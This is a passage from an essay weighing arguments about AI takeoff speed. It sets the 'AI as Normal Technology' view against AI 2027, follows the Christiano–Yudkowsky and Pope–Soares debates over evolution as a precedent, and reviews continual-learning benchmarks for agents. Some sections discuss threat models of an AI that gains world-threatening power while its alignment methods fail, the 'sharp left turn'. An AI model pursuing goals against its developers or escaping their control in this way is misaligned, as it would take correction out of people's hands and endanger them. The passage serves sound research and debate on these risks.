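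### Four stages

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. The examples below come from slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods: researchers make AI more capable | Large language models | Computing power, cost, crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications: companies turn capability into products | An AI code editor | Costly errors, knowledge that nobody has written down |
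| Adoption: people and firms decide to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits, time to learn |
| Diffusion: use spreads and society adapts | Extreme personalization | Company structure, law, regulation |

Applications are most clearly slow to develop where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours, and its lost games harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let developers collect more realistic data, but the process took over two decades because safety concerns limited how much developers could expand each round of testing.

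Tests can also mislead. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests the tool was partly predicting the illness from its treatment. Kapoor and Narayanan think such failures explain why institutions are cautious. They earlier examined about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques.

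### Forty years of electric motors

Their main historical example is electric power. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, and factories began to use electricity that decade. The economist Paul David found that electricity hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor brought little gain. Giving each machine its own small motor worked better, but Newport notes in *On the Dynamo and Email* that this design took decades to catch on. Owners then had to rearrange their factories around production lines, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to learn this by experiment.

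Paul David and Gavin Wright later estimated that productivity growth rose from 1.5 percent a year between 1899 and 1914 to 5.1 percent between 1919 and 1929. At the earlier rate productivity would double in about 47 years, and at the later rate in about 14. So growth sped up fairly abruptly after a long delay. A firm that uses AI through a web browser doesn't need a new building, although it may need a new way of working.

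### Effects and abilities

This history is good evidence that economic effects lag behind technical ability, but not that ability itself rises gradually. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, and say their argument would hold however fast methods advanced. In a September 2025 guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view.

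Slow diffusion therefore doesn't support the technology precedent, which is about AI's abilities. A model could far exceed its predecessors this month yet leave economic output unchanged for years. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that gradual effects would not show that AI belongs with past technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan have a separate reason for expecting AI to take over AI research gradually. They say AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they see no single moment when self-improvement would begin.

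AI can also cause some harms before it spreads widely. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker can misuse AI without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. They propose strengthening society's defences, which would itself take time.

### Whether superintelligence is a threshold

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that AI will reach a level of intelligence at which these limits stop applying. They argue that no single scale can measure the intelligence of different species, and that the important thing is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. The archaeological record supports this point.

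They conclude that AI is another tool, which will increase what people can do. They also argue that an AI system's power depends on what people let it do. For example, a system couldn't replace a medical researcher, however much medicine it knew, unless society let it run large experiments on patients.

They also don't expect AI to leave people far behind at many real-world tasks, as it did at chess. In forecasting elections, for example, much of the remaining error is due to chance, so they think trained teams with simple software are already close to the best possible performance.

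The AI Futures Project disputed this in its 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It cites a parody that uses similar reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single measure either, since a snake can be longer than a person but thinner, yet a jumbo jet is larger than both. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless. On forecasting, the project points out that observers in 1980 might have thought no one could do better than professional pundits, but that specially selected forecasters, and later teams of them, did.

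Kapoor and Narayanan respond that they never meant the limit was fixed, because better tools and data also improve human forecasts. The remaining disagreement is over whether people working with AI will keep outperforming AI alone. The history of tools is weak evidence on that question, because earlier tools could not take over the user's part of the work.

### The boldest users

The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people at virtually everything. Its members think that the most aggressive users, not the most careful, will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may need years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone. People can use AI much as they would use a human assistant, so they need to reorganize less. The reply cites a study from about 2024 in which 76 percent of doctors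 used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Kapoor and Narayanan object that diffusion depends on how much people use a tool and for what, as well as on whether it is available. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The 12 and 76 percent figures are so far apart that the two surveys probably covered different questions or different groups of doctors, and neither figure measures how often doctors acted on the answers.

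The reply also rejects the idea that the long development of self-driving cars sets a general speed limit. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so software that learned as efficiently would need far less data. This is a fair objection to treating two decades of development as a fixed requirement, but even a car that learned to drive in a week would need permission to use the roads.

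The reply's most important argument is that an AI laboratory can use its own model at once, without finding customers or waiting for regulators. If the model speeds up AI research, capability could rise very quickly while most other companies are still deciding what to buy. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles in the outside world, such as the need for real-world data. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

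### Where the two groups agree

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will broadly be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. They also agreed that if such systems came into use within a decade, the result would not be normal at all.

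Strong AGI could do its own adapting. When a machine takes over one task, people usually move to another, but strong AGI could learn the new task as well as they could. It might also work out how to reorganize a company around itself, whereas factory owners took decades to learn how to reorganize around earlier technologies.

The groups disagree about how anyone could build strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan think it would require a long feedback loop with the real world, and expect humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and expect the decisive acceleration to come when AI fully automates AI research. The history of electricity can't settle this disagreement, because electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them.

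### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6 percent of American adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, up 10 percentage points in a year. Most of the growth was outside work. According to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, use at work rose from 33.3 to 37.4 percent between August 2024 and August 2025, while use outside work rose from 36.0 to 48.7 percent.

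Use of generative AI at work has continued to grow. Nearly four in ten employed adults used it for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about three in ten in late 2024, according to a chart by Dror Poleg based on the same tracker. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in 80 percent of occupations and for 40 percent of job tasks, at least a fifth of workers used it. In most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half did.

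It is unclear whether generative AI is spreading faster than the personal computer did. By an early estimate, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20 percent had adopted personal computers within three years. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that the comparison ignores hours of use. In August 2024, generative AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, which they say raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

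Firms report modest use and little measurable benefit. In a May 2026 survey of businesses in one region of the United States, 34 percent said a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly (St. Louis Fed, *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*). In another survey, described in a news summary, 70 percent of firms used AI, and executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4 percent over three years, or less than half a percent a year (TBPN Digest, *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact*, 2026). By comparison, electrification came with a rise of 3.6 percentage points in annual productivity growth.

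Individual workers report larger gains. In November 2024, 20.5 percent of people who had used generative AI in the previous week said it saved them at least four hours of work that week, according to ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025). The FRED Blog reports that the share of work hours saved has risen steadily in later surveys by the same researchers. These savings are self-reported, and they raise a firm's output only if workers use the time productively and no other step holds up the work.

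Some barriers to adoption can fall quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. Use rose sharply in 2025, when GPT-5 began to select the model automatically. Use had been low partly because people had to pick the model from a menu, which is much easier to change than a factory.

So far, AI's effect on the economy fits the normal-technology view. But ChatGPT appeared only four years ago, which is early to judge. The equivalent date for electricity, counting from the opening of Edison's station, is 1886. The data also fit *AI 2027*, which predicts gradual diffusion before strong AGI. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from both sides looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none.

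### Use inside the laboratories

AI has spread much faster among the companies that build it. In 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that AI wrote 30 percent of the company's code. By late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. This supports the AI Futures Project's claim that laboratories don't have to wait for the rest of society to adopt AI.

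The share of code that AI writes still overstates how much AI speeds up research, because the rest of the work becomes a bottleneck, as Benjamin Jones emphasizes. If writing code takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI eliminates that time, research goes only about 1.7 times as fast (1 / 0.6). To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to save 90 percent of the researcher's total time, including time spent choosing and interpreting experiments. The joint statement predicted such bottlenecks in AI research.

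It also said that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, in a post about a Google experiment, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues described mounting evidence that AI agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They criticized Google for not releasing the code or logs, and the finding doesn't extend to every kind of work. Still, the evidence weakens one of the reasons for expecting AI to remain a tool, and it bears more directly on takeoff than the number of office workers who use a chatbot in a given week.

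## Whether evolution was selecting for what makes humans powerful

According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, the rise of humans is the usual evidence for a discontinuous takeoff. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano accepts that humans rose suddenly but rejects E3, the premise that AI development resembles human evolution in the respects that made that rise so sudden. He rejects it because AI laboratories train their models to be useful at work such as programming and research, while natural selection never favoured apes for anything of the kind.

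### Smooth on one measure, sudden on another

Chimpanzees have to find food, avoid predators and get on with their group. Skill at technology, science or building on inherited knowledge would help them only a little with this, so selection hardly favoured it. Christiano thinks the skills chimpanzees need must overlap somewhat with these others, or humans would never have evolved. But he wouldn't be surprised if a few simple changes could make a chimpanzee much better at technology or culture.

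What selection favours can also change quickly. As a species and its surroundings change, a skill that brought no extra offspring may start to bring many. Christiano argues that natural selection steadily improves whatever it currently favours, while other abilities can improve suddenly.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo's 2020 reply, quotes two reasons Christiano gave for why natural selection went so long without favouring such a valuable ability. Natural selection has no foresight, so it can't favour a skill for its future usefulness to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, even though a group whose members all do so can outcompete every other species.

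AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly. An AI with a chimpanzee's level of intelligence would be very different from a chimpanzee, because its developers would have put that intelligence to practical use. In an interview he said it was conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outperform humans at both.

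*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares natural selection to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, because the company had built up an overhang, a stock of unused ability that one further step can release at once. This could happen only under a chief executive who had not cared about profit for years, and few AI companies have a chief executive like that.

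Past technologies weakly support this, since measures of how well a product served its purpose jumped less often than features such as its size.

### Two traits in numbers

Suppose selection always favours general ability, which rises by 10 points per period. A species' general ability limits how good it can get at culture, so a species with a general ability of 30 could reach at most 30 at culture. Skill at culture starts at 1 and improves only in periods when selection favours it too. In each of those periods, the species closes 80 percent of the gap between its current skill and its limit.

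| Period | General ability | Culture, favoured only from period 6 | Culture, favoured throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 18 |
| 3 | 30 | 1 | 28 |
| 4 | 40 | 1 | 38 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 48 |
| 6 | 60 | 48 | 58 |
| 7 | 70 | 66 | 68 |
| 8 | 80 | 77 | 78 |

If selection does not favour culture until period 6, culture leaps from 1 to 48 in a single period, although general ability never rises by more than 10. If selection favours culture from the start, culture rises without a leap, and the species ends up at almost the same level. Christiano thinks apes followed the first path and AI will follow the second.

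However, these numbers assume that even a species with a general ability of 10 can support some culture. Suppose instead that culture is impossible, or useless, until general ability passes 55. Selecting for culture earlier then has no effect, and culture still jumps from 1 to 48 in period 6. So Christiano's argument requires both that selection changed what it favoured and that the neglected ability was possible and useful all along.

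### How much the human case can show

Christiano's story can weaken the evolution precedent even if he isn't certain of it. The rise of humans is evidence that intelligence comes in jumps only if that rise would be surprising without such jumps, and it wouldn't be very surprising if selection changed direction. He argued that the probability we would give his story before looking at the human case limits how much we can learn about intelligence from that case.

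For example, a forecaster might start with a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that intelligence jumps even when developers aim for it. If she gives Christiano's story a 50 percent chance, the sudden rise of humans is at most twice as likely on the jumpy view as on the smooth one, so her odds can rise to at most 2 to 4, or 33 percent. If she gives his story a 10 percent chance, her odds can rise to as much as 10 to 4, or 71 percent.

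Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that theories which explain away a few awkward facts often deserve a low starting probability. That is a fair warning, but biologists have good reasons, independent of the human case, to think that natural selection lacks foresight and acts mostly on individuals. It is less certain whether earlier apes could have developed culture.

### Why other animals lack advanced culture

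Ngo split Christiano's argument into two questions. The first is whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems. He put the probability of yes at 50 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second, though he found both questions hard to define.

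A reader calculated in the comments that if Christiano needs a yes to both questions, and the answers are independent, his argument has a 15 percent chance of being right. The reader asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that he was several levels deep in an argument about an argument, that with each level he became less confident he was discussing the right thing, and that he had left out most of the relevant considerations.

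On the first question, *Continuing the takeoffs debate* credits chimpanzees with good general skills, such as memory, and good social skills, such as reading each other's emotions. They lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. No other animal has even a rudimentary language, including parrots, which can pronounce words perfectly well. Ngo considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was to be the most important:

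| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't very useful to a species whose other abilities are below human level | 40% | Usefulness could leap once the other abilities are in place |
| Selection doesn't directly favour it in such species | 45% | Developers who aim for it could avoid a leap |
| It is too complex for such species to evolve | 15% | Important new skills could come quickly once AI has their prerequisites |

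Culture might be of little use to most animals because its benefits rise steeply with the accuracy of copying. It may also be more useful in a large group, where there are more people to learn from.

Christiano's argument depends on the explanation that selection didn't favour culture. It is hard for selection to favour language, because a speaker gains nothing without a listener. Listeners also need protection against lies, and speakers need assurance that others will reciprocate. But animals have overcome similar obstacles to other kinds of cooperation, often by helping relatives first, and the biologist Kevin Laland suggests that language also began among relatives. If chimpanzees could evolve altruism, it is odd that they never evolved a simple culture, which would have helped them even more. Ngo still gave the highest probability to the explanation that selection didn't favour culture,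 because he could imagine people breeding chimpanzees to have useful cultural skills in a few thousand years.

Complexity is the hardest of the three to judge. Human infants learn language very easily. If that ability depended on general skills that had evolved earlier, chimpanzees may have been far from having it.

The two explanations that predict a leap even for a developer who aims at culture from the start have a combined probability of 55 percent. These probabilities are one person's very rough guesses, and the archaeological record can't do much to improve them. Complex stone tools appeared long after brains began to grow, which fits equally well with a late change in what selection favoured and with a skill that only large brains could support.

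Ngo suggested a thought experiment that would be a cleaner test. In each generation, people breed the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilization, until the monkeys build one. He leaned slightly towards expecting their progress to be about as abrupt as ours. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, expected it to be much smoother, provided the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture.

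### What developers might overlook

Even if natural selection missed something simple, AI researchers could miss something too. Ngo's example is the field's dismissal of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of an early type of neural network. He doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could bring chimpanzees enormous benefits. AI researchers could observe humans, but had learned little from doing so about how human intelligence works.

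Shah objected in the comments that Ngo had misread the argument. In Shah's view, even developers who searched as blindly as natural selection would make smooth progress, as long as they judged every system by how useful it was. He compared the human case to that of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra after years of physics and learns it unusually fast. A graph of her skill at algebra would show a jump, but it would be strange to call her earlier neglect of algebra an oversight, because she had been trying to learn physics.

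He also thought Ngo had the effect of ignorance backwards, because deep understanding makes big breakthroughs possible, as it did with nuclear weapons. Ngo replied that ignorance can have either effect. Researchers who can't make big breakthroughs will progress smoothly, but those who are just slow to notice one will build up an overhang while they look in the wrong direction.

I think Shah describes Christiano's argument correctly, but Ngo's doubts survive the correction.

 

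Aiming at the right target produces smooth progress only if small steps towards it are useful and somebody takes them. When the two-trait example had a threshold at 55, favouring culture from the start made no difference.

### Training for what is easy to measure

Ngo also pointed out that developers can want a model to be useful without training it for usefulness. Gradient descent reduces whatever error the developers measure. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict text and hoped the skills it learned would carry over to other tasks. Training then produces abilities that aren't quite the ones the developers wanted, a mismatch Ngo calls "capabilities misspecification". An important ability could then stay low for years and rise sharply once training began to reward it, much as culture does in the table.

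Christiano had partly anticipated this. He accepted that a single system's abilities often jump during training, but said the same doesn't happen to the field as a whole. Ngo thought this was plausible for the past, but expected the problem to get worse as AI systems generalize more widely, in ways people understand poorly.

A footnote in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives a good reason to side with Christiano here. An AI can be valuable without being good at every part of a job, because people can fill in for the abilities it lacks. For example, a model that writes good code but chooses experiments badly is still useful to a laboratory. A wild animal gets no such help and has to be competent all round to survive, so an ape that was brilliant at toolmaking but hopeless at finding food would starve.

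### A new mechanism or more of the same

Yudkowsky responded to *Takeoff Speeds* in September 2021, and he and Christiano argued about it in online chats that continued into November. Yudkowsky granted that generality should develop somewhat differently when people aim for it, but denied that it would therefore develop smoothly.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general. Building a nuclear plant requires skills in many fields that no ape ever needed, and natural selection would never have supplied them one at a time. Yet humans acquired the capacity for all of them at once, through a fairly small number of genetic changes. Yudkowsky concludes that some modest addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must make many fields accessible together, whatever natural selection favoured.

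This is a strong argument that such an addition exists. It doesn't show that a weaker version would be worthless, and Christiano's case depends on weaker versions being useful. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that flew at all rather than enlarging one that flew badly. Christiano saw no reason to think intelligence depends on a single missing ingredient of this kind. If it did, he expected developers to include a crude form of it early, even at some loss of speed, because it would be so useful.

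The biology is compatible with both views, since the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain but nobody knows how much its wiring changed.

A writer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, noted that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares share Christiano's premise that natural selection did little to optimize for general intelligence. But they use it to argue for a fast takeoff, because a designer who aimed directly at science might achieve it with much less than a human brain.

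### Investing in cheetahs

Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine an investor who wants to breed faster animals. For almost all of human evolution, she would have copied tricks from falcons and ignored humans, who are slow. Humans became faster than cheetahs only when they were intelligent enough to build cars, and by then they had taken over the planet. If AI developed in the same way, the most dangerous line of research might attract little money until it was nearly finished.

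Christiano thought this was the wrong job to consider, and asked instead when AI could help design better robots, which might be long before it could make a better robot itself. Evolution offers no parallel, because apes did not help natural selection design apes. He expected mediocre AI to be extremely valuable for research, and to attract huge investment, years before any AI could take over the world.

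Christiano also denied that intelligence had become useful so late. He argued that human brains are very good at controlling bodies, and that a human brain in an elephant's body would probably beat an elephant without using tools, perhaps after some practice. Yudkowsky found this view strange, and Christiano admitted he didn't know much about the subject.

Leading laboratories increasingly use AI for research, which fits Christiano's expectation but is also compatible with Yudkowsky's theory. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* says that both men expected steady growth, though Yudkowsky expected it to last only until everyone suddenly dies, and that they struggled to find predictions that would distinguish their views, apart from a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

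### Whether profit leaves large improvements undiscovered

Christiano's expectation of smooth progress relies on two generalizations. Big jumps are rare when many people are working on a problem and making steady progress, and many people work on a problem when solving it would be worth a lot of money. Natural selection had no counterpart to the second, since nothing directed extra effort towards abilities that would be useful later.

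Yudkowsky thought this gave investors too much credit. He argued that inventors often succeed at the edge of a large field, where few others are looking, as the Wright brothers did while the rest of the world spent far more on other ways to travel. He also pointed out that no earlier cryptocurrency had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He thought regulation makes the problem worse because it can stop a moderately capable AI from earning much, which hides the value of the research behind it. Christiano agreed that his own position depends on transformative AI coming from the mainstream, and he expected much more work to go into it than went into the language models of 2021.

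In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample to Christiano's view in EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play. He first believed it was at least ten times as efficient as earlier programs. A later estimate put the gain at about fourfold, and Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold. DeepMind published similar results almost immediately, so the small team behind EfficientZero hadn't been far ahead. Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano's view had done better here. It was a minor test, though, because hardly anyone stood to make money from learning Atari games quickly.

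One reader objected that Christiano's rule depends on what counts as a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight before the Wright brothers, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was more crowded. After any jump in AI, someone could defend the rule by saying that the technique behind it had been a small field of its own.

Christiano answered that in important fields a new technique usually starts out worse than the old one and attracts serious investment before overtaking it. He gave solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples. Observers can then follow both trends and estimate when they will cross. This makes his claim easier to test, because it would fail if an obscure technique suddenly beat every well-funded rival at a very lucrative job.

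He doesn't consider such an event very unlikely. He gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff by his own economic definition, and he gave 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expects.

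## Whether human progress took off because learning stopped dying with the learner

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares draws an alarming prediction from the evolution precedent. He predicts that some team will build an AI that can work well far outside its training. It will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and become able to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He expects the methods that had kept it obedient to stop working at the same moment. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

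Human evolution supports both parts of Soares's prediction, that an AI's abilities will carry over to new fields and that the goals its developers want it to have won't. People reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering, and records such as the highest speed and altitude of anything that flies began rising much faster once humans arrived. Natural selection also favoured apes that left many descendants, yet people invented condoms once they could reason about reproduction. Soares adds a reason that doesn't depend on evolution. Many different training tasks reward the same habits of accurate thinking, so those habits should transfer, but nothing similar pulls an AI's goals towards the ones its developers want. An AI wouldn't have to redesign itself for this to happen, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning themselves.

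Soares knew that some people would attribute human power to the invention of culture, which AI can't invent again. He chose not to argue the point, but the AI researcher Quintin Pope made it the centre of his reply.

### Learning lost at death

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human progress took off because culture let each generation build on what the last had learned, not because brains suddenly improved. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn disappears when they die. Natural selection slightly changes the mix of genes, and the next generation has to start again. Human children instead learn part of what their parents knew. Brains had already been fast learners for a very long time before culture let what they learned accumulate.

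Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. There are about 31.5 million seconds in a year, so one person's brain makes

2 × 31.5 million × 20 = about 1.2 billion updates,

while natural selection makes one. If one part in 10,000 of this learning survives the learner, culture keeps the equivalent of

1.2 billion / 10,000 = 120,000 updates

per generation. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change.

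The rate of updates and the length of a generation hardly matter, because halving either still leaves culture tens of thousands of times faster than biological evolution. The share of learning that survives the learner matters more, and Pope assumes its value. If one part in a million survives, culture is 1,200 times as fast as evolution, but if only one part in a billion does, it is barely faster.

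The weakest step is treating a brain update and a generation of selection as comparable units. A brain update may record only where someone left her keys, while a generation of selection tests every gene variant in a population at once. Over time, selection produced eyes, immune systems and the brain itself. Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more, because the brain is a better learner than evolution, but nobody has measured the two on a common scale. If one generation of selection were worth 100,000 brain updates, culture would have almost no advantage.

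The figure of 100,000 means little. Dates are better evidence, and they make it clear that culture changes much faster than genes do. Industry has transformed human life in about eight generations, far too few for a useful gene variant to spread through a large population.

But a difference in speed doesn't guarantee a jump. If the share of learning that outlived the learner had risen slowly from one part in a billion to one in 10,000, progress would have sped up slowly too. Many young animals already learn by watching their parents, so the share was not zero before humans. And if culture was of little use to animals until their brains or groups grew larger, as Ngo thought possible, that growth had to come before culture could keep learning from being lost. AI might go through a similar change.

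### Why Pope expects no repeat

Gradient descent stores what a model learns in its weights, and AI developers keep those weights. They don't delete the model after billions of steps of learning and keep only a slight change to its design. Pope argues that an AI project could repeat the human jump for the same reason only if it gave an inner learning process about a billion times the resources of the outer process that shapes it, and left the inner one unsupervised. Of the systems researchers have built with two such levels, one used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the inner level as in the outer, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner level's computation.

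Developers do waste something when they train a new model from scratch. But each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9,

or 11 percent, of what the newest one uses. If each uses three times as much, the total is 50 percent. Even perfect reuse of all that earlier computing would therefore bring nothing like the gain that Pope attributes to culture.

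Pope rejects one route to a fast takeoff and accepts two others. AI could do AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around when AI starts contributing more than people do. Or AI could gather its own training data, for example by running biology experiments to get better at bioengineering. He expects either to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the previous one.

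### Whether the human jump is still evidence

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that the routes Pope accepts look very much like culture. People worked out how to train other people and prepared material for teaching their children. An AI that improves training methods or training data does the same for its successors. He also asks why the advantage has to be a billionfold, when the new process only has to be better than the old one at what matters. If many copies of a model could work as human-level researchers at machine speed, he expects AI research to speed up by orders of magnitude and takeoff to vast superintelligence to take a few years at most.

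Pope had already accepted that takeoff might be fast. He replied that a sharp left turn also requires existing alignment methods to stop working. He considered AI research only slightly similar to human culture, and data gathering moderately similar.

Mowshowitz and Pope disagreed more about what the human case can show. Mowshowitz imagined a history in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible. He argued that anyone who had seen that history would expect a gentler future for AI, so the history we did see must count as evidence too. Pope thought the imagined history was close to impossible, because so much learning was being lost when learners died that human progress would have taken off whether or not intelligence has a general tendency to jump.

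As with Christiano's story about natural selection changing direction, the surer a forecaster is that Pope's mechanism would have produced the human jump by itself, the less she can learn from the jump. If she is 90 percent sure, the jump can raise her estimate of the chance of such a tendency from 20 percent to at most 22 percent. Mowshowitz agreed that there would be no reason to cite evolution if its path was certain enough in advance, but he didn't think it was. His argument is stronger, because researchers still can't say how much of the human rise was due to better copying and how much to language, fire, larger groups or changes in the brain's wiring. Pope's mechanism therefore weakens the evolution precedent, but the precedent still provides some evidence.

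### Choosing ideas and building on them

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and neuroscience, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But his *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) argues that Pope explains only how people pass ideas on, and that for knowledge to grow, people must also pick out the good ideas and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data.

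AlphaZero could improve by itself in a similar way, because the rules of chess determine which side has won. Proof-checking software can provide the same kind of test in mathematics. Law, military strategy and philosophy have no such test, so people rely partly on a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they know, and that sense improves with practice. Pope agrees that a model can train itself only where there is some way to tell its better outputs from its worse ones, and that most of the important fields lack a reliable test.

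In January 2025 Byrnes thought that publicly available models didn't have this combination of abilities to any significant degree. They could often criticize an idea well, but they didn't retain the criticism. A person who discovers a mistake stops believing it, and scientists leave it out of the next textbook, but a model whose weights don't change may repeat it in its next conversation.

Byrnes uses human history to illustrate the learning ability that AI models lack. Humans 100,000 years ago had brains similar to ours, and their descendants invented nuclear weapons without anyone from outside giving them better brains or teaching them science. AI models have improved mainly because people gave them more computing power, better data and new training methods. If models could learn as people do, they could keep improving without any of these.

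This argument avoids much of Pope's objection because it doesn't depend on how slow natural selection is. The waste Pope describes, of learning lost when the learner dies, could end only once, but human knowledge has kept growing, and growth sped up again with industry. The argument doesn't establish that AI would gain the ability suddenly, though. Byrnes himself expects the change to be more gradual than a single training run and suggests it might take a couple of years.

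### What AI agents keep from one task to the next

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that most current systems lack it, since a language model normally remembers nothing of one conversation in the next. In this respect AI does resemble Pope's animals. Developers can try to update a model's weights with what it learns, or leave the weights unchanged and save notes, files and reusable procedures for it to read later.

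Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that notes aren't enough for a model to learn a new subject. He imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. The model passes the text through a fixed number of layers to write each new word, and Byrnes thinks this allows too few steps to understand eigenvectors, which make no sense to anyone who doesn't understand matrices. Writing notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to make sense of those from scratch too. A student can learn the subject in a few months because her brain changes as she reads.

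One commenter replied that a model could learn to write explanations it can easily understand later, and that current AI research may not require new concepts as deep as linear algebra. Another pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a method from the company Sakana that almost instantly turns a document into a small change to a model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. Nobody has run his experiment, so the limits of notes remain uncertain.

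In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes and files help AI agents on ordinary tasks. They gave five leading agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each, and compared how the agents did when they kept their files and history from earlier problems with how they did when they started each problem afresh. A quarter of the way through the time, the agents scored an average of 24.0 points higher with their history, on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with their history.

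So the agents' experience survived, but it mostly saved them time and did not produce cumulative culture. Each series had only three to five problems, which may have been too few to show such an effect.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) used longer professional assignments, in 120 series of five levels each. Agents could keep notes and skills but had to pass each level to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7 percent of all levels and finished 23.3 percent of the series. A low score can reflect difficult work rather than poor learning, and these totals say little about whether the system improved. If an agent had a constant 75 percent chance of passing any level it reached, it would finish

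0.75⁵ = 24 percent

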